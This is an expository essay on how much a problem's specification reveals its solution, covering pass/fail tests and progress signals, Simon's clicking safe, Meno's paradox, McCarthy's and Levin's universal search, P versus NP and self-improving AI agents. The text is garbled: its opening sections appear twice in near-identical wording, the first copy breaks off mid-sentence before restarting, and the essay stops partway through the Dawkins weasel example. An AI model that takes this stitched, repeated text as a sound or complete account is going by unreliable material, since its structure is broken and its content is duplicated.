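# Can a Problem Be Specified Without Already Solving It? Progress Signals in Search, Learning and Self-Improving Systems

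## Tests, progress signals and methods of solution

Many tasks, in computing and outside it, are searches in which someone tries answers from a large collection until one meets a given requirement. Mathematicians look for proofs this way, and engineers look for designs. Companies that train language models (programs that generate text) let a model attempt the same problem many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Whoever sets up such a search has to supply a way to tell a solution from a failure, and it helps a great deal to supply a way to tell whether the search is getting closer. How much of the solution does a person already have to know to supply either one?

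A specification may contain a pass/fail test, a progress signal or a method of solution, and the equation 7x + 3 = 4x + 18 can illustrate all three. Anyone can test a proposed value of x by substituting it and comparing the two sides. The value x = 2 fails because it gives 17 and 26, while x = 5 passes because it gives 38 on both sides. This pass/fail test accepts or rejects a proposed solution without showing how close a rejected one came. The size of the gap between the two sides is a progress signal, a graded measure of whether one failed attempt is nearer to a solution than another. The gap is 15 at x = 0, 12 at x = 1 and 9 at x = 2, so a person who knew no algebra could keep adjusting x to reduce the gap until it reached zero. Algebra provides a method of solution. Subtracting 4x and then 3 from both sides, and dividing both by 3, gives x = 5 without trying any values.

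The equation is unusual in having a test, a progress signal and a method of solution that all take little computation. In chess, the test for a won game is simple, because anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. But nobody has a method that plays perfectly from the opening position, so chess programs rely on estimates of how promising a position looks.

The founders of artificial intelligence defined a problem by the test for its solution. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, called a problem well-defined if a machine can check whether a proposed answer is valid. They noted that one way to solve such a problem is to try all possible answers in order, but that this is inefficient. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky called all such problems trivial "in one sense", because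 a blind search through every possibility will eventually find a solution if there is one. But he put the number of move choices in a full search at about 10⁴⁰ for checkers and about 10¹²⁰ for chess, and thought that even a computer made out of every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search chess.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training language models, makes the same observation. According to the paper, adding a source of candidate answers turns any test into a solver, so the difference between checking and finding is the computation the search takes. The P versus NP question, the best-known open problem in computer science, asks whether that computation can always be avoided, or roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

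### Simon's safe

The economist Herbert Simon, another founder of artificial intelligence, used the example of a safe in *The Sciences of the Artificial* to show how much a progress signal can shorten a search. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which gives 10²⁰ combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly will go through about half of them on average before the door opens. At one trial a second, this takes about 1.6 trillion years. Now suppose the safe is defective, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar can turn the first dial until it clicks, leave it there and move on to the second. Each dial takes about 50 trials on average, so the whole safe takes about 500, or eight to nine minutes at the same rate.

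The test is the same for both safes: the door opens or it stays shut. The number of combinations is the same too, and so is the one that works. Only the signal differs. (A burglar who finds the combination on a slip of paper has a method, and needs one trial.)

A signal can also be partial. If only five of the ten dials click, the burglar can set those five in about 250 trials, but the five silent dials still have 10¹⁰ possible combinations. At one combination a second, finding the right one would take about 160 years on average. The clicks reduce the work by a factor of ten billion, but opening the safe still takes too long to be practical.

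The search space is the set of all candidates that a searcher could propose, which for Simon's safe is the 10²⁰ combinations. The objective is the quantity the searcher is trying to maximise. A burglar who works by ear is trying to maximise the number of dials that have clicked, from zero to ten, but wants an open door. The click count is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. This proxy is perfect because ten clicks and an open door always occur together.

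Turning one dial at a time and keeping each change that raises the count is hill-climbing, which means moving repeatedly to a nearby candidate that scores better. Each combination has 990 neighbours that differ from it in one dial. If three dials are wrong, exactly three of those neighbours score higher. As long as the door is shut, at least one neighbour scores higher, so a search that keeps trying neighbours cannot get stuck.

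A small change to the mechanism stops this from working. Eight dials click as before, but the last two are linked. They give a loud click, worth two points, when both are correct, a faint click, worth one point, when both are at zero, and no click otherwise. Zero is not the correct setting for either. A burglar who has the eight ordinary dials right and the linked pair at zero has nine points out of ten, and moving any single dial loses a point. This combination is a local optimum, meaning that it scores better than all its neighbours but is not the best there is. To escape it, the burglar must move both linked dials at once, trying up to 10,000 pairs of settings without any guidance from the score. Minsky had this kind of trouble in mind when he warned that hill-climbing may do more harm than good in a space with the wrong structure.

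Minsky also observed that a device that can pick the better of any two attempts lets one define progress, provided its preferences are consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). A machine can then be asked to do the best it can in the time available. But the comparator doesn't define a goal, so it can't indicate when to stop. Much of engineering is like this. Engineers can tell that a new engine burns less fuel than the old one without having any idea what a finished engine would be.

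A comparator, however good, does not by itself beat exhaustive search. The searcher also needs to know which candidates are similar, so that a good result can guide the choice of the next attempt. A burglar who hears every click from the safe but spins all ten dials at random after each trial gains nothing from the clicks. They become useful when the burglar knows that the dials work independently and can therefore turn one while holding the other nine still.

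*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a study of language models writing competition proofs, argues that a reliable test does not necessarily provide a progress signal. People expect a model to grade proofs better than it writes them, because grading seems easier, and so they use its grades to guide its next attempt. But the relative ease of grading only justifies relying on the model to judge whether a proof is correct. A new idea may be real progress and still lower the grade by exposing new difficulties.

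### Reward, value and self-improvement

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers it receives for actions or outcomes, such as 1 for winning a chess game and 0 for anything else. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The value function gives the total future reward the agent can expect from a given state. A chess position may bring no immediate reward but have a high value because it usually leads to a win. A reward given only when the safe opens is a pass/fail test written as a number, and an accurate value function would serve as a progress signal. The environment supplies the reward, but the agent has to estimate values, which is harder in practice.

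So far the thing that does the searching has stayed fixed. The Dartmouth proposal already listed self-improvement among its topics, on the guess that a truly intelligent machine would engage in it. A self-improving system changes its own code, weights or procedures and keeps the changes judged to be improvements. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, give a formal version for agents built on large language models and similar networks. They write the agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the numerical weights of the network and Σ for its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it. One step of self-improvement is then

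Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁…Aₜ, E(πₜ; Σₜ, Cₜ)).

Here πₜ is the policy that the weights and scaffold jointly produce, and Cₜ is the context of tasks in which the agent works. E is a procedure that the agent itself runs in that context to produce a learning signal, such as a record of what happened, a critique, a verification result or a proposed edit. U uses this signal and the agent's past configurations to make a lasting change to θ or Σ. An agent that only accumulates notes during a conversation and then loses them has not improved itself in this sense.

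The formula does not guarantee that Aₜ₊₁ is better than Aₜ. Whether it is better depends on the signal and on how U uses it. Roman Yampolskiy's classification of such systems, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts, has three levels. The first is plain self-modification, where a program alters its code without necessarily performing any better. The standard example is a computer virus that keeps rewriting itself. The second, weak recursive self-improvement, raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. The third, strong recursive self-improvement, raises the system's capacity to improve. According to that paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction, based on whether a change that the system keeps also alters how it produces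 the next one.

Someone still has to provide the standard of "better", and its source is not always obvious. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO represented its own rules of thumb as pieces of code that it could rewrite and test. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism that Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, report that its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. On this account, the user's judgment was a good part of EURISKO's test. *SIA* (2026) describes a system intended to work without such a user. It receives a task specification and a verifier, a program that checks results, and is then supposed to improve both its scaffold and its weights with no further human help. People therefore have to put whatever they know about what counts as success into the specification and the verifier before the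 system starts.

### Two claims about prior knowledge

One claim is that stating a problem requires knowing its solution. This resembles Meno's paradox, the ancient puzzle of how anyone can look for a thing they do not know, or recognise it when they find it. The equation above looks like a plain counterexample, since a person can write it down without knowing that x is 5. Simon's safe is a harder case, since the lock can separate the right combination from the wrong ones only because somebody built the right one into it.

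Present-day tests sometimes resemble the lock more than the equation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes applying a standard from writing one. Applying a standard means judging something that already exists, whereas writing an answer key, a detailed marking scheme or a suite of software tests means generating something from scratch. In the paper, language models wrote the standards, and their test suites tended to reject correct answers that differed from the expected ones. So checking may not be easier than solving for a person or model who has to write the check. This seems to depend largely on whether stating a problem means giving a general condition, as the equation does, or listing the answers that will pass.

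The other claim is weaker in one way and, I would expect most readers to feel, more plausible.

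## Tests, progress signals and methods of solution

Many tasks, in computing and outside it, are searches in which someone tries answers from a large collection until one meets a requirement. Mathematicians look for proofs this way, and engineers look for designs. Companies that train language models (programs that generate text) let a model attempt the same problem many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Whoever sets up such a search has to supply a way to tell a solution from a failure, and it helps a great deal to supply a way to tell whether the search is getting closer. How much of the solution does a person have to know already to supply either one?

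A problem's specification may contain a pass/fail test, a progress signal or a method of solution, and the equation 7x + 3 = 4x + 18 can illustrate all three. Anyone can test a proposed value of x by substituting it and comparing the two sides. x = 2 fails because it gives 17 and 26, while x = 5 passes because it gives 38 on both sides. This pass/fail test doesn't show how close a rejected value came. The size of the gap between the two sides does, so it can serve as a progress signal, a graded measure of whether one failed attempt is nearer to a solution than another. The gap is 15 at x = 0, 12 at x = 1 and 9 at x = 2, and someone who knew no algebra could keep adjusting x to shrink it until it reached zero. Algebra is a method of solution. Subtracting 4x and then 3 from both sides gives 3x = 15, and dividing by 3 gives x = 5, without trying any values.

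The equation is unusual in having a test, a progress signal and a method of solution that all take little work. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, so the test for a won game is simple. But nobody has a method that plays perfectly from the opening position, so chess programs instead use estimates of how promising a position looks.

The founders of artificial intelligence defined problems by their tests. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) called a problem well-defined if a machine can check mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. They noted that trying all possible answers in order is one way to solve such a problem, but an inefficient one. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky argued that all such problems are in one sense trivial, because a blind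 search through every possibility will eventually find a solution if there is one. But the search can be far too long to carry out. He put the number of move choices in a full search of checkers at about 10⁴⁰ and of chess at about 10¹²⁰, and thought that even a computer made out of every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search chess.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training language models, makes the same observation. It argues that any test becomes a solver when combined with a source of candidates, so finding an answer differs from checking one in how much computation the search takes. The P versus NP question, the best-known open problem in computer science, is roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, and so always avoid a long search.

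### Simon's safe

Herbert Simon, an economist and another founder of artificial intelligence, gave an example in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that shows how much a progress signal can shorten a search. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly will go through about half of them on average before the door opens, which takes about 1.6 trillion years at one trial a second. Suppose instead that the safe is defective, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar can then turn each dial until it clicks and move on to the next. Each dial takes about 50 trials on average, so the whole safe takes about 500, or eight to nine minutes.

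The test is the same for both safes: the door opens or it stays shut. The number of combinations is the same too, and so is the one that works. Only the signal differs. (A burglar who finds the combination on a slip of paper has a method, and needs one trial.)

A signal can also be partial. If only five of the ten dials click, the burglar can set those five in about 250 trials, but the silent ones still have 10¹⁰ combinations. Trying one a second, he would need about 160 years on average to find the right one. The clicks have cut the work to a ten-billionth of what it was, but opening the safe is still impractical.

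The search space is the set of all candidates a searcher could propose, which for Simon's safe is the 10²⁰ combinations. The objective is the quantity the searcher tries to maximise. A burglar who works by ear tries to maximise the number of dials that have clicked, from zero to ten, but the goal is to open the door. The click count is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. For this safe the proxy is perfect, because the door opens exactly when all ten dials have clicked.

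Turning one dial at a time and keeping each change that raises the count is an example of hill-climbing, which means repeatedly moving to a nearby candidate that scores better. Each combination has 990 neighbours that differ from it in one dial. If three dials are wrong, exactly three of those neighbours score higher. As long as the door is shut, at least one neighbour scores higher, so a search that keeps trying neighbours cannot get stuck.

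A small change to the mechanism spoils this. Suppose eight dials click as before, but the last two are linked. The linked pair gives a loud click, worth two points, when both dials are correct, a faint click, worth one, when both are at zero, and no click otherwise. Zero is not the correct setting for either. A burglar who has the eight ordinary dials right and the linked pair at zero has nine points out of ten, and moving any single dial loses a point. This combination is a local optimum, a candidate that scores better than all its neighbours but is not the best overall. To improve on it, the burglar has to move both linked dials at once, trying up to 10,000 pairs of settings without any guidance from the score. Minsky had already warned that hill-climbing may do more harm than good in a space with the wrong structure.

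Minsky also considered a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two attempts. He observed that it lets one define progress, provided its preferences are consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and ask a machine to do the best it can in the time available. But the comparator doesn't define a goal, so it doesn't indicate when to stop. Engineers are often in this position, able to tell that a new engine burns less fuel than the old one without knowing what a finished engine would be.

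Even a very good comparator does not by itself beat exhaustive search. The searcher must also be able to use a good result to choose the next attempt, which requires knowing which candidates are similar. Suppose a burglar is opening a safe with ten dials, and each dial clicks when it is set correctly. The clicks are no use if the burglar spins all ten dials at random after each trial. They help when the dials work independently and the burglar knows this, because the burglar can then hold nine still while turning the tenth.

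*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a study of language models writing competition proofs, argues that a reliable test does not necessarily provide a progress signal. Because grading a proof seems easier than finding one, people expect a model to grade better than it solves, and they use its grades to guide its next attempt. But that comparison only supports using grades to judge whether a proof is correct, not to measure progress. A new idea may bring the solver closer to a proof and still expose new difficulties, which lower the grade.

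### Reward, value and self-improvement

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The reward is the number it receives for an action or outcome, such as 1 for winning a chess game and 0 for anything else. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The value function gives the total future reward the agent can expect from a given state, so a chess position may bring no immediate reward but still have a high value because it usually leads to a win. A reward that arrives only when the safe opens is a pass/fail test written as a number, while an accurate value function would serve as a progress signal. The environment supplies the reward, but the agent has to estimate the values itself, which is harder in practice.

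So far the thing that does the searching has stayed fixed. The Dartmouth proposal already listed self-improvement among its topics, on the guess that a truly intelligent machine would engage in it. A self-improving system changes its own code, weights or procedures and keeps the changes that it, or some outside evaluator, judges to be improvements. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, give a formal version for agents that run on large language models and similar networks. They write the agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the numerical weights of the network and Σ for its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it. One step of self-improvement is then

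Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁…Aₜ, E(πₜ; Σₜ, Cₜ)).

Here πₜ is the policy that the weights and scaffold together produce, and Cₜ is the context of tasks in which the agent works. E is a procedure that the agent itself runs in that context to produce a learning signal, such as a record of what happened, a critique, a verification result or a proposed edit. U uses the signal and the agent's past configurations to make a lasting change to θ or Σ. An agent that takes notes during a conversation and then loses them has not improved itself in this sense.

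Whether Aₜ₊₁ is better than Aₜ depends on the signal and on how U uses it, not on the formula alone. Roman Yampolskiy's classification of such systems, presented in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), allows for this by starting with self-modification, in which a program changes its code without necessarily performing better. The standard example is a computer virus that keeps rewriting itself. The next level, weak recursive self-improvement, raises performance within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement raises the capacity to improve, and according to the same paper no deployed system has convincingly reached it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction, based on whether a change that the system keeps also alters how it produces the next change.

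Someone still has to provide the standard of "better", and it is not always obvious where that standard comes from. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code that it could rewrite and test. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism that Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, report that its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. On this account, the user supplied a good part of EURISKO's test. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that is meant to improve both its scaffold and its weights without further human help once it has a task specification and a verifier, which checks results. People therefore have to put everything they want to tell the system about success into the specification and the verifier before it starts.

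### Two claims about prior knowledge

The claim that stating a problem requires knowing its solution resembles Meno's paradox, the ancient puzzle of how anyone can look for something they do not know, or recognise it when they find it. The equation above looks like a clear counterexample, since a person can write it down without knowing that x is 5. Simon's safe is less clear-cut, since the lock can separate the right combination from the wrong ones only because somebody built the right one into it.

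Present-day tests are sometimes closer to the lock than to the equation. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes applying a standard, which means judging something that already exists, from writing one, which means generating an answer key, a detailed marking scheme or a suite of software tests from scratch. When language models wrote the test suites, the suites rejected too many correct alternatives. So writing a check may be no easier than solving the problem, for a person or a model, even when applying the check is easier. The difficulty seems to depend largely on whether stating a problem means giving a general condition, as the equation does, or listing the answers that will pass.

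The other claim is that a useful progress signal requires knowing the solution, or a good part of it, even if a test can be easy to obtain. The clicking safe fits this view well, because every click reveals one of the ten numbers. Other signals seem to require less knowledge. Chess players find it helpful to count the pieces on each side, though they don't know perfect play, and anyone who can subtract can calculate the gap between the two sides of an equation. Minsky thought that people usually have some basis for detecting improvement, "however flimsy", since a problem they knew nothing about would hardly interest them. A defender of the claim can answer that the piece count helps only in positions where it happens to agree with the winning line. When a player can win by giving up the queen, the count is misleading, and someone who doesn't know the winning line can't tell from the count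 which kind of position is on the board.

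## Whether a solution can be recognised before it is known

Meno's paradox comes from Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Socrates and a young aristocrat named Meno have tried and failed to say what virtue is, and Socrates suggests that they look for the answer together. In the translation that Ebrey (2014) gives in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, Meno asks how Socrates will search for a thing "when you don't know at all what it is". And if he should happen to hit upon it, how will he know that this is the thing he didn't know? Socrates turns the challenge into a dilemma, which, with Meno's worry about recognition added, runs as follows:

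1. Either you know what you are looking for or you do not.
2. If you know it, there is nothing to look for.
3. If you do not know it, you cannot look for it, because you have no idea what to look for and would not recognise it if you found it.
4. So looking for anything is either pointless or impossible.

People do find things out, so something must be wrong with the argument. Twentieth-century philosophers disagreed about whether answering it requires appealing to a special kind of knowledge.

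### Polanyi's argument and the replies to it

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that scientists must know things they cannot put into words, which he called tacit knowledge. His argument, in a passage of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that Rekveld reproduces in *more Meno*, begins with how scientists find problems. To see a good problem, Polanyi thought, is to sense a connection among facts that nobody has yet connected. Suppose a scientist could state everything she knows. If she can state the connection, she has already solved the problem, and if she can't, she has nothing to look for. Since scientists do see problems and go on to solve them, Polanyi concluded that some of their knowledge must be tacit.

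Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, answered that one can escape the paradox without appealing to tacit knowledge. Simon (1976), in *Discussion: The Meno Paradox*, agreed and credited Bradie with seeing that Polanyi's version depends on a false premise, "if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem". But Bradie had only given an example, and Simon wanted to describe the general conditions under which the premise fails.

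A person who has a test for a solution can recognise one without knowing it in advance. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described problem solving as generating possible solutions, one after another, until one of them satisfies the "problem defining test".

The search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture is a clear case. In 1769 Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. Anyone who hoped to refute him knew exactly what to look for: four numbers whose fifth powers do add up to one. For almost two centuries nobody had such numbers. Then in 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin found some with a computer:

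27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Lander and Parkin disproved Euler's sum of powers conjecture by finding that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check by hand that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Lander and Parkin could recognise the solution by the same arithmetic, without knowing any of the numbers in advance.

The paradox therefore uses "know what you are looking for" in two senses. Premise 2 is true if knowing means having the answer, because a person who has the answer needn't search. Premise 3 is true if not knowing means lacking even a test for recognising the answer. People with a problem usually have a test but no answer, so neither premise applies to them.

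Ebrey argues that Meno had a harder case in mind than finding lost keys or a geometric proof. Someone looking for their keys knows what keys are, and someone looking for a proof knows the result to prove and what counts as proving it. But Socrates wanted a definition of virtue that picked out the single thing that makes all the different virtues virtues. He also held that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know any part of it such as justice, before knowing what it is. If so, the searcher can't use anything known about virtue to check a proposed definition, and only the right definition itself could serve as the test. The paradox therefore still applies where the test is the very thing that people are looking for, as it partly is when a problem's requirements emerge only during the work.

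People can also apply some tests that they can't write down. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. Readers saw at once that the counterexamples were genuine. They then proposed new definitions, found counterexamples to those too, and still haven't agreed on one. This seems to be just what Polanyi described, since the readers judge cases correctly by a standard they can't state.

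Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025), in *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, think that a contrast between stated and unstated knowledge doesn't explain enough, because it allows for two levels of difficulty and they count three. Checking a counterexample is trivial, inventing one is moderately hard, and producing a definition that has none is very hard. They attribute these differences to the amount of work involved, since finding a sound definition takes many searches for counterexamples, and each search means checking many cases. On this view, people can judge single cases but have no finished definition in their heads, and getting one would take a great many judgments. Baumgaertner and Molyneux admit that judging a case feels instant and that nobody notices the steps. A follower of Polanyi could reply that such unnoticed steps are close to what Polanyi meant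 by "tacit".

### Choosing a problem and a direction

Having a test explains how people recognise an answer, but Polanyi was also asking how they recognise a good problem. In a text collected under the title *The Competitiveness of Nations in a Global Knowledge-Based Economy*, he writes that recognising a problem that is both solvable and worth solving is a discovery in its own right. The test for Euler's conjecture doesn't show whether any suitable numbers exist, whether a year of work would be enough to find them, or which to try first. Nor does it show that the conjecture is worth working on, since mathematicians could write down millions of others with equally clear tests, nearly all of them of no interest to anyone. The replies by Bradie and Simon don't answer this part of Polanyi's argument.

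Some of the guidance is knowledge that a person can state, rather than tacit knowledge, and some of that comes from the test itself. For example, every fifth power leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so if the remainders of four fifth powers add up to 4, their sum can't be a fifth power. Checking remainders rules out about half of all sets of four numbers before anyone has added up their fifth powers. Dietterich and Bennett's *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving* treats this as a general way to improve a program that generates candidates and tests them, by moving information from the test into the generator so that the program never produces candidates that were bound to fail. It is unclear how far this explains a good mathematician's sense of direction. Nobody has written down everything such a person uses, and Polanyi's stronger claim, that nobody could, remains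 unproven.

### McCarthy's well-defined problems

John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, had been working on the link between problems and tests since 1952. His paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956) shares the proposal's definition of a well-defined problem as one with a test for proposed solutions, but describes the test in more detail. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure.) The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. If the solution is incorrect, the test may reject it in a finite number of steps or run forever without giving a result.

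This allowance matters because some natural tests behave that way. Suppose the task is to find a computer program of at most 50 characters that prints at least a million digits and then stops. The obvious test is to run each candidate and count the digits it prints. If the program stops, the tester has a verdict. If it is still running after a week, it may stop later or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which for every program. The problem is still well-defined under McCarthy's definition, because the test will eventually confirm any correct answer.

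A few years later, in the early 1960s, McCarthy complained in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* that people often confuse problems with procedures for solving them. He defined a problem by the criterion that determines whether to accept a proposed solution, and added: "One can understand a problem completely without having any method of solution." This contradicts the premise of Polanyi's argument that Simon later called false. The criterion is enough for recognising a solution, though one might object to the word "completely", since a person who can only check answers may not know why the problem is hard or what would follow from solving it.

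Such a test is also enough to find a solution by trying every candidate in order, if time doesn't matter. With McCarthy's kind of test, a searcher who waits for each test to finish will get stuck on the first one that never ends. McCarthy avoided this by limiting the number of steps. The machine gives the first candidate one step of testing, then gives each of the first two candidates two steps, then each of the first three candidates three steps, and so on. Every candidate eventually gets as many steps as its test needs, so the machine will find a solution if there is one. If there is none, it goes on forever, and in McCarthy's words it "will never know enough to give up".

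McCarthy compared this method to looking for a proof by going through all possible English essays. He considered several improvements. For example, instead of trying answers directly, the machine could try procedures that compute an answer from the details of the problem. It could also try simpler procedures early. He thought each refinement would help with difficult problems but make for a slower start. But he wrote that all of these methods "have no concept of partial success", and that knowing when one is close is a great advantage in a search. In a 1982 commentary, he recalled that working backwards from the test alone hadn't seemed promising even when he wrote the paper, and that he had spent most of his time thinking about methods that use knowledge of facts.

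### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin found a much better way to find a solution using only a test. He stated a theorem in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* that any search problem of a very broad kind has an algorithm whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible, apart from a small addition for reading the input. Levin's algorithm needs only a test that runs quickly, without any insight into the problem.

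The algorithm tries programs instead of answers. Each program is a string of bits (zeros and ones). The algorithm runs all programs side by side and divides the computer's time among them according to length. A program of *l* bits gets 2^(−*l*) of the time, so one of 10 bits gets 1/1,024 and one of 11 bits gets half as much. The programs are written in a code in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so these shares add up to no more than the whole. Whenever a program puts out a candidate answer, the algorithm tests it and counts the testing time as part of that program's share. It stops at the first answer that passes.

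Suppose that some program of length *l* solves the problem in *t* steps, testing included. It receives one step in every 2^*l*, so it will have had its *t* steps once the whole search has taken

2^*l* × *t*

steps. The search is over by then, or sooner if another program has succeeded first. Nobody has to know which program will do it, or even that a fast one exists. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, in *Frontier Search*, give a slightly more exact bound, which is at most twice as large, and they call the multiplying factor "prohibitively large".

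If a solver is 10 bits long and needs only one second to find and check its answer, Levin's search finds that answer within about 17 minutes. For a 20-bit solver with the same running time, the limit is 12 days, and for a 50-bit solver it is about 36 million years. Fifty bits is roughly six characters of ordinary text, and few useful programs are that short.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that this factor depends on the complexity of the best solver and not on the particular case. Blind guessing takes many times more work with each character added to the answer. By contrast, Levin's search is slower than the best solver by the same factor on small and large cases, so its running time grows no faster than that of the best possible method, although the factor "can be astronomically large".

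Others have tried to shrink this constant factor. *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) studied whether the exponential dependence on program length, which this search shares with two other results of Levin's, could be made polynomial. Marcus Hutter, in *The fastest and shortest algorithm for all well-defined problems* (2002), described an algorithm that ignores every program without a proof of correctness. According to the blog post *Searching for Bobby Fisher*, this reduces the multiplying factor to 5. But Hutter's algorithm has to search for those proofs, which adds an enormous constant to the running time at the start.

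Levin doubts that the constants have to be huge. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2021), he notes that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet they can prove Fermat's theorem. He infers that people have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing built in. Every bit that a programming language wastes doubles the length of the search, so a usable search would need a very economical language. Levin suspects that the brain has one, because people largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, though he says this is only a feeling. His view is close to that of Polanyi, who thought that a sense of hidden order guides research, but Levin takes this sense to be an algorithm that somebody might one day write down.

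### Whether quick checking implies quick finding

Levin's theorem compares his search with the best program for a problem, but it doesn't establish how fast that program is. For some problems, the best program might be hardly any faster than trying everything. The P versus NP question is, roughly, whether any problems with quickly checkable answers are like this.

In a satisfiability problem, the task is to make a series of yes-or-no choices that together satisfy all the given conditions. For example, a host may invite any of Ann, Bob and Carl, under four conditions: at least one of Ann and Bob must come; Ann will come only if Carl does; Bob and Carl refuse to meet; and so do Ann and Carl. Checking all eight possible guest lists shows that only inviting Bob alone meets all four conditions.

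Checking a list stays easy as the party grows. With 100 possible guests and 500 conditions, the host compares each condition with the list. But the number of possible lists is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion lists a second would need 40 trillion years to check them all, and each additional possible guest would double the time.

Here "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P.

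Stephen Cook in 1971, and Levin independently, showed that some problems are universal, meaning that a computer can quickly translate every other problem with quickly checkable answers into them. Satisfiability is one of these problems. A quick method for guest lists under arbitrary conditions would therefore also be a quick method for scheduling, for breaking most codes and for finding mathematical proofs of any reasonable length. If even one problem in NP has no quick method, satisfiability has none either.

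If a quick method for satisfiability exists, Levin's search is slower than that method by at most a constant factor, which doesn't affect whether a method counts as quick. So if any program can quickly find the right guest list whenever there is one, Levin's search already does. Computer scientists have had Levin's search for half a century and know that it is useless in practice, but they don't know whether it is quick in this technical sense.

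Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ. Levin is more guarded, because he thinks common sense is a poor guide to how hard a computation has to be. His example is Andrey Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet mathematician of the time, who challenged his seminar with the belief that multiplying two long numbers has to take a number of steps proportional to the square of their length, as the school method does. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster way, and Andrei Toom improved on it.

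The question also concerns the worst cases, whereas modern satisfiability programs often solve practical problems with many thousands of choices, because these tend to have a structure that a program can exploit. Knowing the structure means knowing something about the solution, or at least about where to look for it, and Achille and Soatto have tried to measure how much such knowledge helps. They consider a solver that has a reliable test. It could always find an answer by brute force, so past experience can only save time. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, had pointed out that someone who has solved related problems can describe a good solver more briefly by reusing parts of earlier solutions. If this shortens the description from 100 bits to 70, Levin's search becomes 2³⁰, or about a billion, times faster. Achille and Soatto prove a general version, in which the logarithm of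 the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that past data and the solution share, so each bit of relevant knowledge can at best halve the search time.

In this account, Polanyi's foreknowledge shortens a search but isn't a precondition for searching, as the paradox would need it to be. Achille and Soatto assume that the test is given and reliable, and they set aside cases in which the searcher must also learn the test. Within that limit, Meno's argument fails. Anyone who has a test for a well-defined problem can start looking, will eventually reach the answer if one exists, and will recognise it. But a searcher who knows nothing else may need longer than the present age of the universe to find a solver that runs in one second and is only 59 bits long, a little over seven characters.

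## How much of the solution a progress measure contains

Adding a progress signal to a test can shorten a search from far longer than the age of the universe to seconds. The biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program that looks for a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, each of which can be any of 27 symbols (the capital letters and the space), so there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible strings. Singling out one of them takes about 133 bits (28 × log₂27), or about 133 yes-or-no answers that each halve the possibilities. A computer that guessed a billion whole strings a second would take about 4 × 10²³ years on average to find the line.

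Dawkins's program starts with a random string and copies it many times with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target line, "Methinks it is like a weasel", and repeats the process with that copy. In the run he printed, it reached the line in 43 generations.

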